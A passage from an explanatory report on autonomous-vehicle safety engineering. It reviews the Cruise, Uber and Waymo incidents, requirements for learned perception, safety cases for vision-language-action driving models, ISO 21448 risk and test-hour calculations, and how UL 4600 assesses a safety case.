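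Road trials would have had almost no chance of finding the problem. The circumstances were so rare that Cruise needed about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations to work out when it could recur. Analysis would have been much quicker. If the collision detector is wrong, the car may stay put and block a lane when it should have pulled over, or pull over and possibly drag somebody. The second mistake is far worse, so the car should stay put when in doubt.

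In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car could have avoided dragging the person it hit by waiting for remote confirmation before moving. According to Koopman and Widen (2024) in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Cruise tried to present the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. The first impact was unusual, but engineers did not need to foresee it to write a rule for what a car should do after hitting someone.

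### A school bus with its lights flashing

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm retracts. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but driving on too early. Waymo recalled the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation.

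Waymo's cars were also designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could classify a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction and move it out of the way. The requirements to wait and to avoid obstruction were both reasonable, but the design lacked a rule that staying stopped takes precedence. The feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August, which made the cars worse in this respect by changing how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

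Analysts could have looked for conflicting requirements. A company with 400 requirements has 79,800 pairs, but most never apply at the same moment, and a pair that requires the car both to stay and to go because of the same bus should stand out. Testing could plausibly have found the fault too, if Waymo had rerun a varied set of school-bus scenarios on the new release. Instead, field monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release went out widely. There were no crashes, so counting them would not have revealed the fault.

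Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November, but the violations continued. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district recorded 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that an update would solve the problem. One car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

A pass on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a car that stopped correctly and then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The recalled fault concerned priorities within the software, whereas here the car acted on wrong advice from a person. Testing the software alone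 would not reveal this problem. The analysis has to include remote staff as part of the system and cover what the car should do when their answer conflicts with its camera images. The case also slightly weakens Koopman's suggestion for the Cruise crash, since the person giving remote confirmation can be wrong.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

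Other gaps have emerged in the same way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed but did not stop. Perception worked, but the specified response was too weak. Another recall covers cars that could enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA notes that Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had a software remedy. Waymo shrank the ODD because it could not yet meet the requirement.

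### Harm without a collision

A car that stays put whenever it is unsure is safer for a person underneath it but may block a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Koopman and Widen, who cite these figures, say nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents harmed a person. They still consider the incidents a safety problem because help arrives later and firefighters have to deal with the car instead of the fire.

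Koopman and Widen argue that the usual definitions of safety obscure such harm. Under ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, so a car that stops in front of a fire station exactly as designed presents no hazard. This definition assumes, in their words, that a system which "perfectly implements its design intent" will be safe, which is the completeness premise of the requirements-based argument. ISO 21448 does not require a malfunction, but they find that it still concentrates on crashes caused by the vehicle's behaviour.

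They also describe cases that a crash count would miss or understate. Robotaxis have dragged downed power lines along a street. Groups of them have stopped at the same time, once after a nearby concert overloaded the mobile network. Harm can also be distributed unevenly. Eleven of the fire department's 74 incidents occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that needs emergency services more than most.

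The existing definitions can arguably cover these cases. A patient who dies because a robotaxi held up the ambulance has suffered physical harm, and an analyst working under ISO 21448 could list "blocks an emergency vehicle" as a hazard. Koopman and Widen accept that engineers can stretch the definitions further, but their argument is about what engineers do in practice. A team that begins by asking how the car could hit something will write requirements about collisions. The US Department of Transportation now treats interference with first responders as a safety issue. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports the department's statement that a vehicle which "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

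Koopman and Widen propose expanding the definitions to include legal and ethical duties, the vehicle's duty to enforce its own operating limits, and its effects on the people and systems around it. Broader definitions would have drawn attention to school buses and fire engines earlier. They also make completeness harder to show, because they add possible harms, many of which have no reliable statistics. Nobody can yet say how many minutes of delay to fire crews are worth one avoided collision.

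Comparisons with human drivers don't settle the question either. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, and the Waymo car had been the first to stop for it, so it did rather well compared with the drivers around it. But Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA looks for particular defects and has not historically offset them against a vehicle's overall record.

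### Training data in place of a definition

Unlike the missing requirements discussed so far, some requirements for learned components cannot be written down. For example, nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels precisely enough for a programmer to implement the definition. Engineers therefore collect images, have people label the pedestrians, and train a neural network to reproduce the labels.

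Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, explained why learned components are awkward for the V-model, which pairs each level of testing with a written requirement or design. The training data stand in for the requirement, and a reviewer can't read a million images to find what is missing. They listed learning from examples as one of five obstacles, along with the absence of a driver, the complexity of the requirements, algorithms that don't always behave the same way, and the need to keep operating after a fault.

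A person pushing a bicycle, like the woman in Tempe, could be labelled as a pedestrian, a cyclist, or a pedestrian and a bicycle, and whoever writes the labelling instructions has to choose. If the instructions don't cover the case, labellers will choose differently and the network will learn the inconsistency. If the training images contain no such people, the network may learn nothing useful about them.

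A numerical requirement may not reveal the problem. The robotaxi's perception system had to detect 999 out of 1,000 pedestrians. Suppose one pedestrian in 2,000 is pushing a bicycle, and the detector misses all of them but nobody else. It detects 99.95% of pedestrians and meets the requirement, but the car may hit everyone who crosses with a bicycle. A test of 3,000 representative trials would have a 22% chance of including no one pushing a bicycle.

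Engineers can write partial specifications, which are conditions that any correct output must satisfy and that a program can check without a definition of a pedestrian. For example, people don't vanish between camera frames, they aren't four metres tall, and relabelling an object doesn't change its position or past path. Checking the last condition would have caught the fault in Uber's system. But a detector that consistently missed a person could satisfy all of these conditions, so such checks reveal contradictions more easily than omissions.

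Another approach bases requirements on human vision. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the machine's either. They applied eight kinds of change to images and measured how well about 2,000 people performed on the changed images. From these data they derived limits that a program can check. Within those limits, one type of requirement is that the component must remain as correct as before, and another is that its answer must stay the same. They then tested 13 image classifiers and found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

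This is a real advance because it gives engineers a requirement that doesn't need a definition. However, it specifies only how well the component must handle degraded images of things it already recognises, not which things it should recognise. If the component mislabels the unaltered picture of a woman with a bicycle, keeping the same label in poor light doesn't help. Human sight is also a questionable limit at night, when a driver may see nothing but lidar still works.

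Koopman and Wagner proposed avoiding part of the problem with a simple monitor that stops the complex component when it does something unsafe. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using a separate safety subsystem. Such a monitor works well for commands that are unsafe in themselves, such as steering too sharply for the current speed, but it needs its own perception to prevent a collision.

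### How much of the difficulty comes from machine learning

Koopman describes the problem as "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". Nolte and colleagues reply that the open context causes much of the problem. Whatever method engineers use, they have to decide what the vehicle may encounter and how it should behave. If nobody has considered hidden pedestrians, hand-written software will fail to account for them, just as a neural network will.

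They accept that some difficulties are specific to learned components. Engineers can't follow the reasoning of a model with millions or billions of parameters, a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and datasets raise questions about labels and coverage that don't arise with ordinary software. But engineers need to describe the possible inputs carefully for any system on a public road.

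The three cases mostly support Nolte and colleagues. A vehicle programmed entirely by hand would need requirements stating that pedestrians can cross anywhere, that a car should not move with somebody underneath it, and that staying stopped for a school bus matters more than getting out of its way. But recognition also failed in two of the cases. Uber's software did not classify the woman consistently, and Cruise's lost track of the pedestrian's legs. A perfect detector would probably have prevented the Tempe crash even with the requirement missing, because Uber's software could predict the path of a pedestrian it had recognised consistently. Better specification can therefore compensate for some weaknesses in perception, and better perception for some weaknesses in specification.

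ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, deals mainly with the learned component. It defines an AI model as one that draws inferences or makes predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge", which includes neural networks but excludes programs that only follow fixed rules. It gives guidelines for developing the component and monitoring its performance throughout its life. It also calls for tracing the safety of the whole vehicle down to the properties of the component. For example, the requirement "do not hit people who step out from behind vans" could be linked to the images of half-hidden people in the training set.

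Nolte and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 contains no method for making this link. Its process assumes that engineers have already analysed the whole system and written the system's requirements. A company could therefore follow the process carefully and still build an excellent detector from a wrong list of objects to detect.

### Tracing causes to find gaps

A model of causes offers a way to check whether requirements are sufficient. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposes building the safety case for a learned component on such a model. Applied to the Tempe crash, a simple causal chain would run like this:

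person pushes a bicycle → label keeps changing → software discards past positions → no crossing path predicted → late braking → collision

Engineers can then ask which requirement would break the chain. A requirement to keep past positions would break it at the third step. Requiring a longer detection range would not help, because the car detected her in good time. If a chain leads to harm and no requirement breaks it, a requirement is missing.

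Engineers can also test the arrows by changing one thing at a time. They can replay the scene with only the bicycle removed and see whether the label stops changing. Ordinary test statistics can't separate causes so cleanly. If most of the images of people with bicycles were also taken at night, a high failure rate might be due to the bicycles, the darkness or both.

A causal model contains only the causes that people include in it. If nobody thinks of bicycles, the diagram omits the causal chain that involves them, and the requirements can appear complete because they break every chain it shows. Estimating the probability of each causal link also requires data on rare combinations, which are scarce for the same reasons as in scenario testing. It is therefore easier to show with this method that a requirement is missing than to show that no requirement is missing.

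### Driving models without separate parts

All of this assumes that engineers can divide the vehicle into parts. For example, the robotaxi that had to stop for people behind vans had a separate time limit for perception. An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and speed. It has no separate perception stage, so a 0.4-second limit on perception can't be applied to it. Engineers can train the network to also list the objects it detects, but its driving may not depend on that list.

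A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions with an explanation in words. Accepting instructions adds a new kind of hazard, because a passenger may tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) work out what a safety case for such a model might look like, using the research system SimLingo.

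They begin with a standard hazard analysis and add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the model follows a harmless instruction. They list five functions, including processing camera information properly, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then ask what a malfunction of each function would cause in each of nine driving situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing.

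The results are used in two reusable patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, one for arguing that the model rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, since a model that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but could not drive. An algorithm then builds the case from the top down, splitting each goal by hazard, scenario or mode of operation until the goals are small enough to support with evidence.

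The safety argument can therefore still be decomposed, but by situation instead of by component. Engineers can no longer calculate a safe speed from measurements of separate parts. To support the claim "rejects dangerous instructions at an intersection", they have to try instructions at intersections and observe what the whole model does. The goals look like those of a requirements-based argument, but the evidence for them comes from scenario tests, which have to be representative.

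The nine situations cover most of a car's own manoeuvres but don't describe what is around it. A stopped school bus, a person lying on the road and a fire engine would have to be added somewhere under "stopping" or "at an intersection", and the patterns can't ensure that anyone adds them. Instructions are even more open-ended, because the model has to judge the same words differently depending on the scene. "Go round it" is harmless if the obstacle is a parked van but dangerous if it is a school bus with its stop arm out.

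Yu and colleagues treat their patterns as a starting point that analysts should extend when they find deficits. They explicitly limit the SimLingo case to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and randomly behaving vehicles and pedestrians. They require the model to accept safe instructions partly because it would otherwise collect too many penalty points in the simulation. On a real road, the better reason is that an instruction may prevent harm, as when a passenger tells the car to stop because a child has run behind it.

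## How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a broken part. No part broke when Uber's and Cruise's cars hit pedestrians, or when Waymo's cars drove past school buses. The cars did what their software or remote staff directed, and that behaviour was the hazard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in June 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262 still covers broken electronics.

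### From a weakness to an injury

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. A specification insufficiency is a wrong or missing requirement, as when a car cannot interpret an unusual road sign because nobody specified it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as the range of a camera. Uber's car had both kinds, since its software had no requirement to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks and could not classify the woman consistently.

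A weakness of either kind does nothing until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The weakness is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. Even then, nobody may be hurt. The full chain is:

triggering condition → functional insufficiency → hazardous behaviour → somebody exposed to it → failure to control the situation → harm

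Needless braking injures people only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver cannot react in time.

The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising the system. It also covers remote assistance, so its scope includes the case in Austin where a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the driverless lorry, the four areas might contain:

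| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a car cuts in 60 metres ahead | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a hot-air balloon lands in a field beside the road | Area 3: a ladder lies in the lane |

The aim is to shrink area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) until the remaining risk is acceptable. If a trial lorry hits a ladder, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Once the engineers have improved the detector and tested it, the scenario moves to area 1 (known scenarios that are not hazardous). They can also deal with a scenario in area 2 by restricting where the lorry drives. The preliminary version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), told makers to minimise area 3 as far as possible with "an acceptable level of effort", which implies that some unknown hazardous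 scenarios will remain.

The same text suggests picturing each area's size as its share of all scenarios, but this can mislead because scenarios differ in how often they occur and how severe their outcomes are. Area 3 can grow after release, for instance through a software update.

### The process, clause by clause

The working part of the standard has nine clauses. Some of them support a requirements-based argument and others a test-based one:

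| Clause | What the maker does | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specifies the function and the design, including known limits | Requirements |
| 6 | Identifies hazardous behaviour and sets acceptance criteria | Requirements |
| 7 | Searches for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Requirements |
| 8 | Changes the design or restricts its use | Requirements |
| 9 | Chooses test methods and sets targets for them | Connects the two |
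| 10 | Tests the known hazardous scenarios | Both |
| 11 | Evaluates the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios | Tests |
| 12 | Reviews the evidence and recommends for or against release | Both |
| 13 | Monitors the vehicles in service | Observed behaviour |

Clause 10 counts as both requirements-based and test-based because its tests check stated requirements, such as a sensor's range, and show how the vehicle behaves in particular scenarios. If the risk is unacceptable at any stage, the maker goes back to clause 8, changes the design and updates the specification.

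The 2019 version illustrates these steps with an emergency braking system that uses radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead. Its hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. The engineers find that manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans can produce misleading radar echoes, so they limit how hard and how long the system may brake. They then test the known triggers on a track, in simulation or on long drives, and eliminate all of them except a moving drinks can. They accept this one because they assume that cans rarely roll in front of cars. Finally, a long drive on roads typical of the target market provides statistical evidence about triggers that nobody has thought of.

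The example of the drinks can shows how much assessing a known hazard may depend on judgement. It gives no figure for how often a can rolls into the road, so an assessor would have to ask for one.

Under the 2019 text of ISO 21448, the release decision depends on whether the tests covered every intended use and known trigger, and whether the vehicle can reach a safe state when necessary. If both conditions are met and enough testing revealed no hazardous behaviour, the recommendation is acceptance. If hazardous behaviour did appear, the manufacturer can still get a conditional acceptance by arguing that the risk is reasonable and showing this by a set date; in all other cases, the recommendation is rejection.

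Clause 13 was new in 2022. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, monitoring under this clause includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate.

### Searching for triggering conditions

Under clause 7, engineers can start from a known limit of the vehicle and look for scenarios that would expose it, or start from conditions on the road and look for parts of the vehicle that would perform poorly in them.

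Searching in either direction could have led the lorry company to the ladder missing from its hazard list. An engineer who knows that the sensors return a weak signal from thin, low objects can ask which objects on a motorway are thin and low. Another can list what falls off vans and ask which of them the sensors would miss. Using both directions gives the company two chances to find the ladder, although each still depends on somebody asking the question.

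System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives the search more structure. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, credit it to Nancy Leveson at MIT. Analysts draw the vehicle as a set of controllers, sensors, actuators and people who give one another commands and feedback. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the lorry's command to brake, there are four main ways:

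- The lorry does not brake although something is in its lane.
- It brakes although the lane is clear.
- It brakes too late.
- It stops braking too soon.

The first of these covers the ladder, even if nobody has thought of ladders. This is STPA's main advantage over a list of objects, because the number of commands is limited and each can go wrong in only a few ways. The next step, working out what could cause each unsafe command, is open-ended again. The analysts may think of fog and dirty lenses but not of a thin object with a weak echo. They can at least write a requirement to brake for anything solid in the lane, and then ask how the lorry could fail to meet it.

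Analysts using STPA examine people's commands in the same way, including a remote assistant's instruction to proceed.

Once engineers have found a triggering condition, they evaluate under clause 7 whether the vehicle's response is acceptable. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) quote two tests for this in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may create an unreasonable risk for particular road users. The second test stops a maker from hiding a systematic fault in a good average. If one bridge always makes the lorry brake hard, the fleet's overall rate of needless braking may be tiny, but drivers who cross that bridge behind the lorry are in danger every time.

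However, evidence about one condition may not apply to another. For example, a detector that passes in light rain might fail in the spray behind a lorry. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with lidar, reviews earlier work on the standard and finds that none of it examines whether a detector that meets its target under one condition also meets it under another.

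### From tolerated deaths to test hours

The maker can derive the acceptance criterion in clause 6 from one of several principles: the new vehicle should be at least as safe as existing ones, prevent more harm than it causes, carry no risk that the maker could reasonably remove, or add very little to the lowest death rate of any age group. With any of these principles, the resulting rate of harm is often too low to test directly, so the standard's annex converts it into a validation target, a value that a test can reach.

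The conversion follows the chain from hazardous behaviour to harm. Let A be the tolerated rate of severe harm and R the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. Then

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe harm)

R = A / ( P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe harm) )

The zero-failure formula then gives the test duration, which for 95% confidence is about 3/R.

Suppose the lorry sometimes brakes for no reason, and its maker will tolerate 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour from this. The maker assumes that another vehicle is dangerously close behind in 5% of cases, that its driver then fails to avoid a collision in 10%, and that 1% of those collisions are fatal. All these figures are illustrative. The tolerable rate of needless braking is

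R = 10⁻⁸ / (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

or once in 5,000 hours. For 95% confidence, the lorries must drive 2.996 / (2 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 15,000 hours without braking needlessly. A hundred lorries driving eight hours a day could finish in 19 days. Testing for fatal accidents directly would take 300 million hours, so the three probabilities have cut the work by a factor of 20,000.

The maker can also repeat a test this short after each software change, which is impractical with the direct validation that *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) criticises.

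To have a 90% chance of passing, the lorries would still have to be about 28 times better than the limit. If they brake needlessly even once, they fail, and the maker cannot extend the test until the average looks good. Betschinske and colleagues explain that doing so would raise the chance of passing an unsafe vehicle above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The maker has to start a new test, and has to change the vehicle first if the behaviour was serious enough.

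### How much the three guesses matter

The required hours are proportional to the product of the three probabilities, so errors multiply:

| Exposure | No control | Severe harm | Tolerable rate of needless braking | Test hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.005 | once in 625 hours | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | once in 5,000 hours | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
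| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | once in 40,000 hours | 120,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.03 | once in 135,000 hours | 404,000 |

If each guess is too low by a factor of two, the maker needs eight times as many hours. A maker that stopped at 15,000 hours would have shown only that the fatal accident rate is below 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is eight times the limit, and could not discover the mistake from the test itself.

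Errors of this size are quite possible. If the 1% figure comes from three deaths in 300 recorded collisions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At the upper end, the test would take about 43,000 hours.

The 95% confidence in the result also covers only the driving, because the conversion leaves out the uncertainty of the individual probabilities, as Betschinske and colleagues note. They consider this acceptable if the maker presents the result as a refined threshold, but say that including the uncertainty would strengthen the argument. The maker can include it by using an upper bound for each probability and adding up the chances of error. Three bounds and a driving test, each at 95% confidence, together guarantee only 80% confidence. For 95% overall, each would need 98.75%, and the driving alone would take about 22,000 hours even if the upper bounds were no higher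 than the original guesses.

### Objections to the formula

Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, found three faults in the annex's calculation that go beyond the simplicity of an example.

The probability of severe harm has to be conditional on what the vehicle did and where, as well as on the failure to control the situation. If the maker takes its 1% from all rear-end collisions, the figure may be too low for a lorry that brakes needlessly at 80 km/h on a motorway, because most of those collisions may be bumps in town.

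The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can cause the same harm. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice sheets sliding off a lorry's roof. An automated car behind may follow too closely because its sensors could not detect the ice, or it may swerve badly when the ice falls. Either way, the ice can hit the car and injure the people inside, so the maker has to add the risks. If ten behaviours could each cause a fatal collision and the maker allowed each one the full 10⁻⁸, the total could reach 10⁻⁷. The maker can avoid this by dividing the limit among the behaviours.

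Finally, the annex assumes that field data supply the three probabilities, but these depend on the vehicle. Warg and colleagues made a similar point, that an automated vehicle's behaviour partly determines the situations it encounters. An automated lorry that stays in the slow lane might have another lorry close behind it 50% of the time instead of 5%. The test would then take 150,000 hours.

Putze and colleagues propose adding up the risk over every combination of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E:

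P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T)

The better formula corrects the conditions and adds the missing sum. But as they state, it assumes that harm comes only from combinations the engineers have identified. It therefore bounds the known risk but leaves out area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios.

The long drive does include area 3, because it counts needless braking whatever the trigger. Its weakness is that the three probabilities come from cases somebody already understands, and an unknown trigger may not resemble them. Suppose a rare pattern of lights in busy tunnels makes the lorry brake once in 100,000 hours. In those tunnels another vehicle is always close behind, its driver fails to avoid a collision half the time, and one collision in ten is fatal. The rate of fatal accidents from this trigger alone is

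10⁻⁵ × 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is 50 times the limit. Yet the lorries have an 86% chance of driving 15,000 hours without encountering it. To protect against this, the maker could assume less favourable probabilities for unknown triggers than for known ones, at the cost of a longer test.

### Splitting the behaviour instead of the harm

The annex offers another way to save driving, which Betschinske and colleagues trace to the component-level work. The maker splits the hazardous behaviour itself:

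rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × P(hazardous behaviour | trigger)

Suppose the lorry meets a loose object in its lane once in 1,250 hours, and the maker will tolerate hitting one only once in 125,000 hours. Showing this by driving alone takes about 375,000 hours without a hit. But if traffic data establish how often the objects appear, the maker only has to show that the lorry hits fewer than one in 100, which takes about 300 staged encounters without a hit. (The uncertainty in the traffic data would add somewhat to that.)

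Staging the encounters saves a lot of driving, provided that the staged objects resemble those on real roads. However, the maker can stage 300 encounters only with a trigger it has already identified. The method therefore reduces the driving needed to test area 2 (known hazardous scenarios), but area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) still requires long-distance driving.

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing field testing, including both kinds of splitting, Bayesian statistics, simulation and scenario tests. They found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a related specification, which suggested that self-driving cars with a person on standby need about as much real-world test driving as current driver-assistance systems. Makers may not be able to afford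 more, but the risk calculation does not support the suggestion, because without a supervising driver there is one less person to prevent harm.

### What a maker can claim about completeness

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires evidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The manufacturer therefore bounds the risk from these scenarios instead of listing them all. The evidence can support a reasoned case that the residual risk is acceptable, but it does not prove that no unknown hazards remain, and the standard does not require such proof.

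This would have been a real improvement for the lorry company. In 15,000 hours at 80 km/h, the lorries would cover 1.2 million kilometres. If there were one loose object per 100,000 kilometres, they would meet about a dozen objects, and the company would almost certainly discover that its lorries do not brake for ladders. A hazard that appears once in 10 million kilometres would still have an 89% chance of going unnoticed. The case for release would then depend on such hazards being rare enough when taken together, and on people surviving most of them.

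The standard has few firm requirements, so how demanding this is depends on the maker. Putze and colleagues point out that the word "shall" appears only in the objectives, which are abstract, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 don't require a maker to quantify risk. One company could comply by presenting 15,000 hours of driving and a justified calculation, and another by presenting expert opinion that the risk is low.

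Some of this freedom is justified because the standard applies to everything from emergency braking to robotaxis, and no single test length would suit them all. A compulsory number might also encourage manufacturers to invent the three probabilities. But the freedom is least justified in clause 11, because it is very hard for an assessor to challenge a qualitative judgement about hazards nobody has identified.

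Clause 6 also filters hazards crudely. The only criteria are whether a hazard could cause any harm and whether people can generally control it, not how often the situation arises. Putze and colleagues call this a step back from ISO 26262, which grades all three. However, a crude filter discards fewer hazards. Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describe a hands-off driving feature that switches itself on where it should not. The hazard fell below the lowest safety level in ISO 26262, partly because the driver remained responsible, but ISO 21448 still required an assessment of residual risk. They traced the hazard to a possible flaw in what the perception software had learned.

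The definitions cause more practical trouble because "hazard", "triggering condition" and "functional insufficiency" all depend on "hazardous behaviour", which the standard never defines. If a lorry slows slightly for a shadow, one assessor may count this as needless braking and another may not. In a test that allows no failures, whether the lorry passes then depends on the assessor. Putze and colleagues suggest defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, but a manufacturer would still need to fix a threshold in advance, such as braking harder than 3 metres per second squared for more than half a second.

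Researchers are applying the standard to learned driving models. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests how much sensor noise such a model can tolerate and finds that a single limit for all situations is too strict in four of six scenarios. The paper therefore sets a limit for each scenario and caps the share of severe errors. It leaves open how to derive that cap from the level of risk that society accepts, which ISO 21448 does not specify either.

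A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation. DIN dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025, and ISO's project record for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026. The scope in that record is identical to the 2022 edition's. Working drafts come early in ISO's process, so manufacturers will be using the 2022 edition for some time.

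## How UL 4600 judges a safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging whether a manufacturer's whole safety argument is sound, which still needs to be done after the manufacturer has followed ISO 21448. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards body, published it in April 2020. It grew out of a talk at a UL event in 2018, a month after an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in Tempe. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, and companies follow it voluntarily.

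### What the assessor examines

"We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman, UL 4600's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard contains no track test, minimum mileage or pass mark. A company may use whatever sensors, software and tests it likes, as long as it explains in the prescribed way why the result is safe.

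Chapters 5 to 17 set out what the safety case has to cover. Each numbered clause is a requirement, followed by "prompt elements", which are topics to consider under that clause. For example, clause 14.6.2 requires the company to reduce the risks of software updates, and a prompt beneath it covers whether an update also changes what the company should be measuring. UL labels each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list a fifth label, "pitfall".

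According to the scope of the third edition (UL, 2023), a company has to consider every prompt on the lists and argue that the risk is acceptable. It doesn't have to build a vehicle that can handle everything listed. It can often exclude a condition from the ODD instead, but then it has to argue that the exclusion is safe. UL's example is snow, which may start falling during a journey. The company could argue that the vehicle would stop in its lane, and that unexpected snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for such stops to add little risk.

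Suppose one unexpected snowfall a year forces 200 robotaxis to stop in traffic, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to an injury. The exclusion would then cause 0.02 injuries a year. In a city with 30 such snowfalls a year, it would cause 0.6, so the company couldn't reuse the argument there without new evidence.

Experts within the development team assess the technical content of the safety case. An independent assessor then audits it, mainly for completeness and traceability, as Koopman explains in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor may be an employee of the company, although Koopman recommends an outside firm. The company receives no certificate and need not publish anything. The assessor's report states the degree of conformance but does not include the contents of the safety case.

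This division of work matters for mistakes like the one in the robotaxi's speed rule, where the engineers assumed that the car would keep going when it could get past a pedestrian in time. A traceability audit would show that the rule is correctly linked to its hazard and tests. Finding out that the car actually brakes requires a technical review, and UL 4600 makes the company's own people responsible for that review.

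### From a prompt to evidence

*Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023), an account of two webinars by ULSE, UL's standards organisation, gives Koopman's example of a safety case for avoiding pedestrians, one group of vulnerable road users. In it, the vehicle manoeuvres around pedestrians it has detected and stops if it can't. Both actions depend on detection, so the company also needs a claim about perception. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, the 2019 draft of UL 4600 requires at least two measurements for that claim: how often the system misses real objects, and how often it reports objects that aren't there.

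For the robotaxi that passes parked vans, the argument might look like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Consider pedestrians and other vulnerable road users |
| Main claim | The risk to pedestrians in the ODD is acceptable |
| Claim about behaviour | The car steers around detected pedestrians or stops for them |
| Evidence | Track tests with dummies that step out at varied moments |
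| Claim about perception | The car detects at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians within 0.4 seconds |
| Evidence | Rates of missed pedestrians and of false alarms |
| Claim about the tests | The pedestrians in the tests resemble those in the ODD |
| Evidence | A survey of who walks on these streets, and when |

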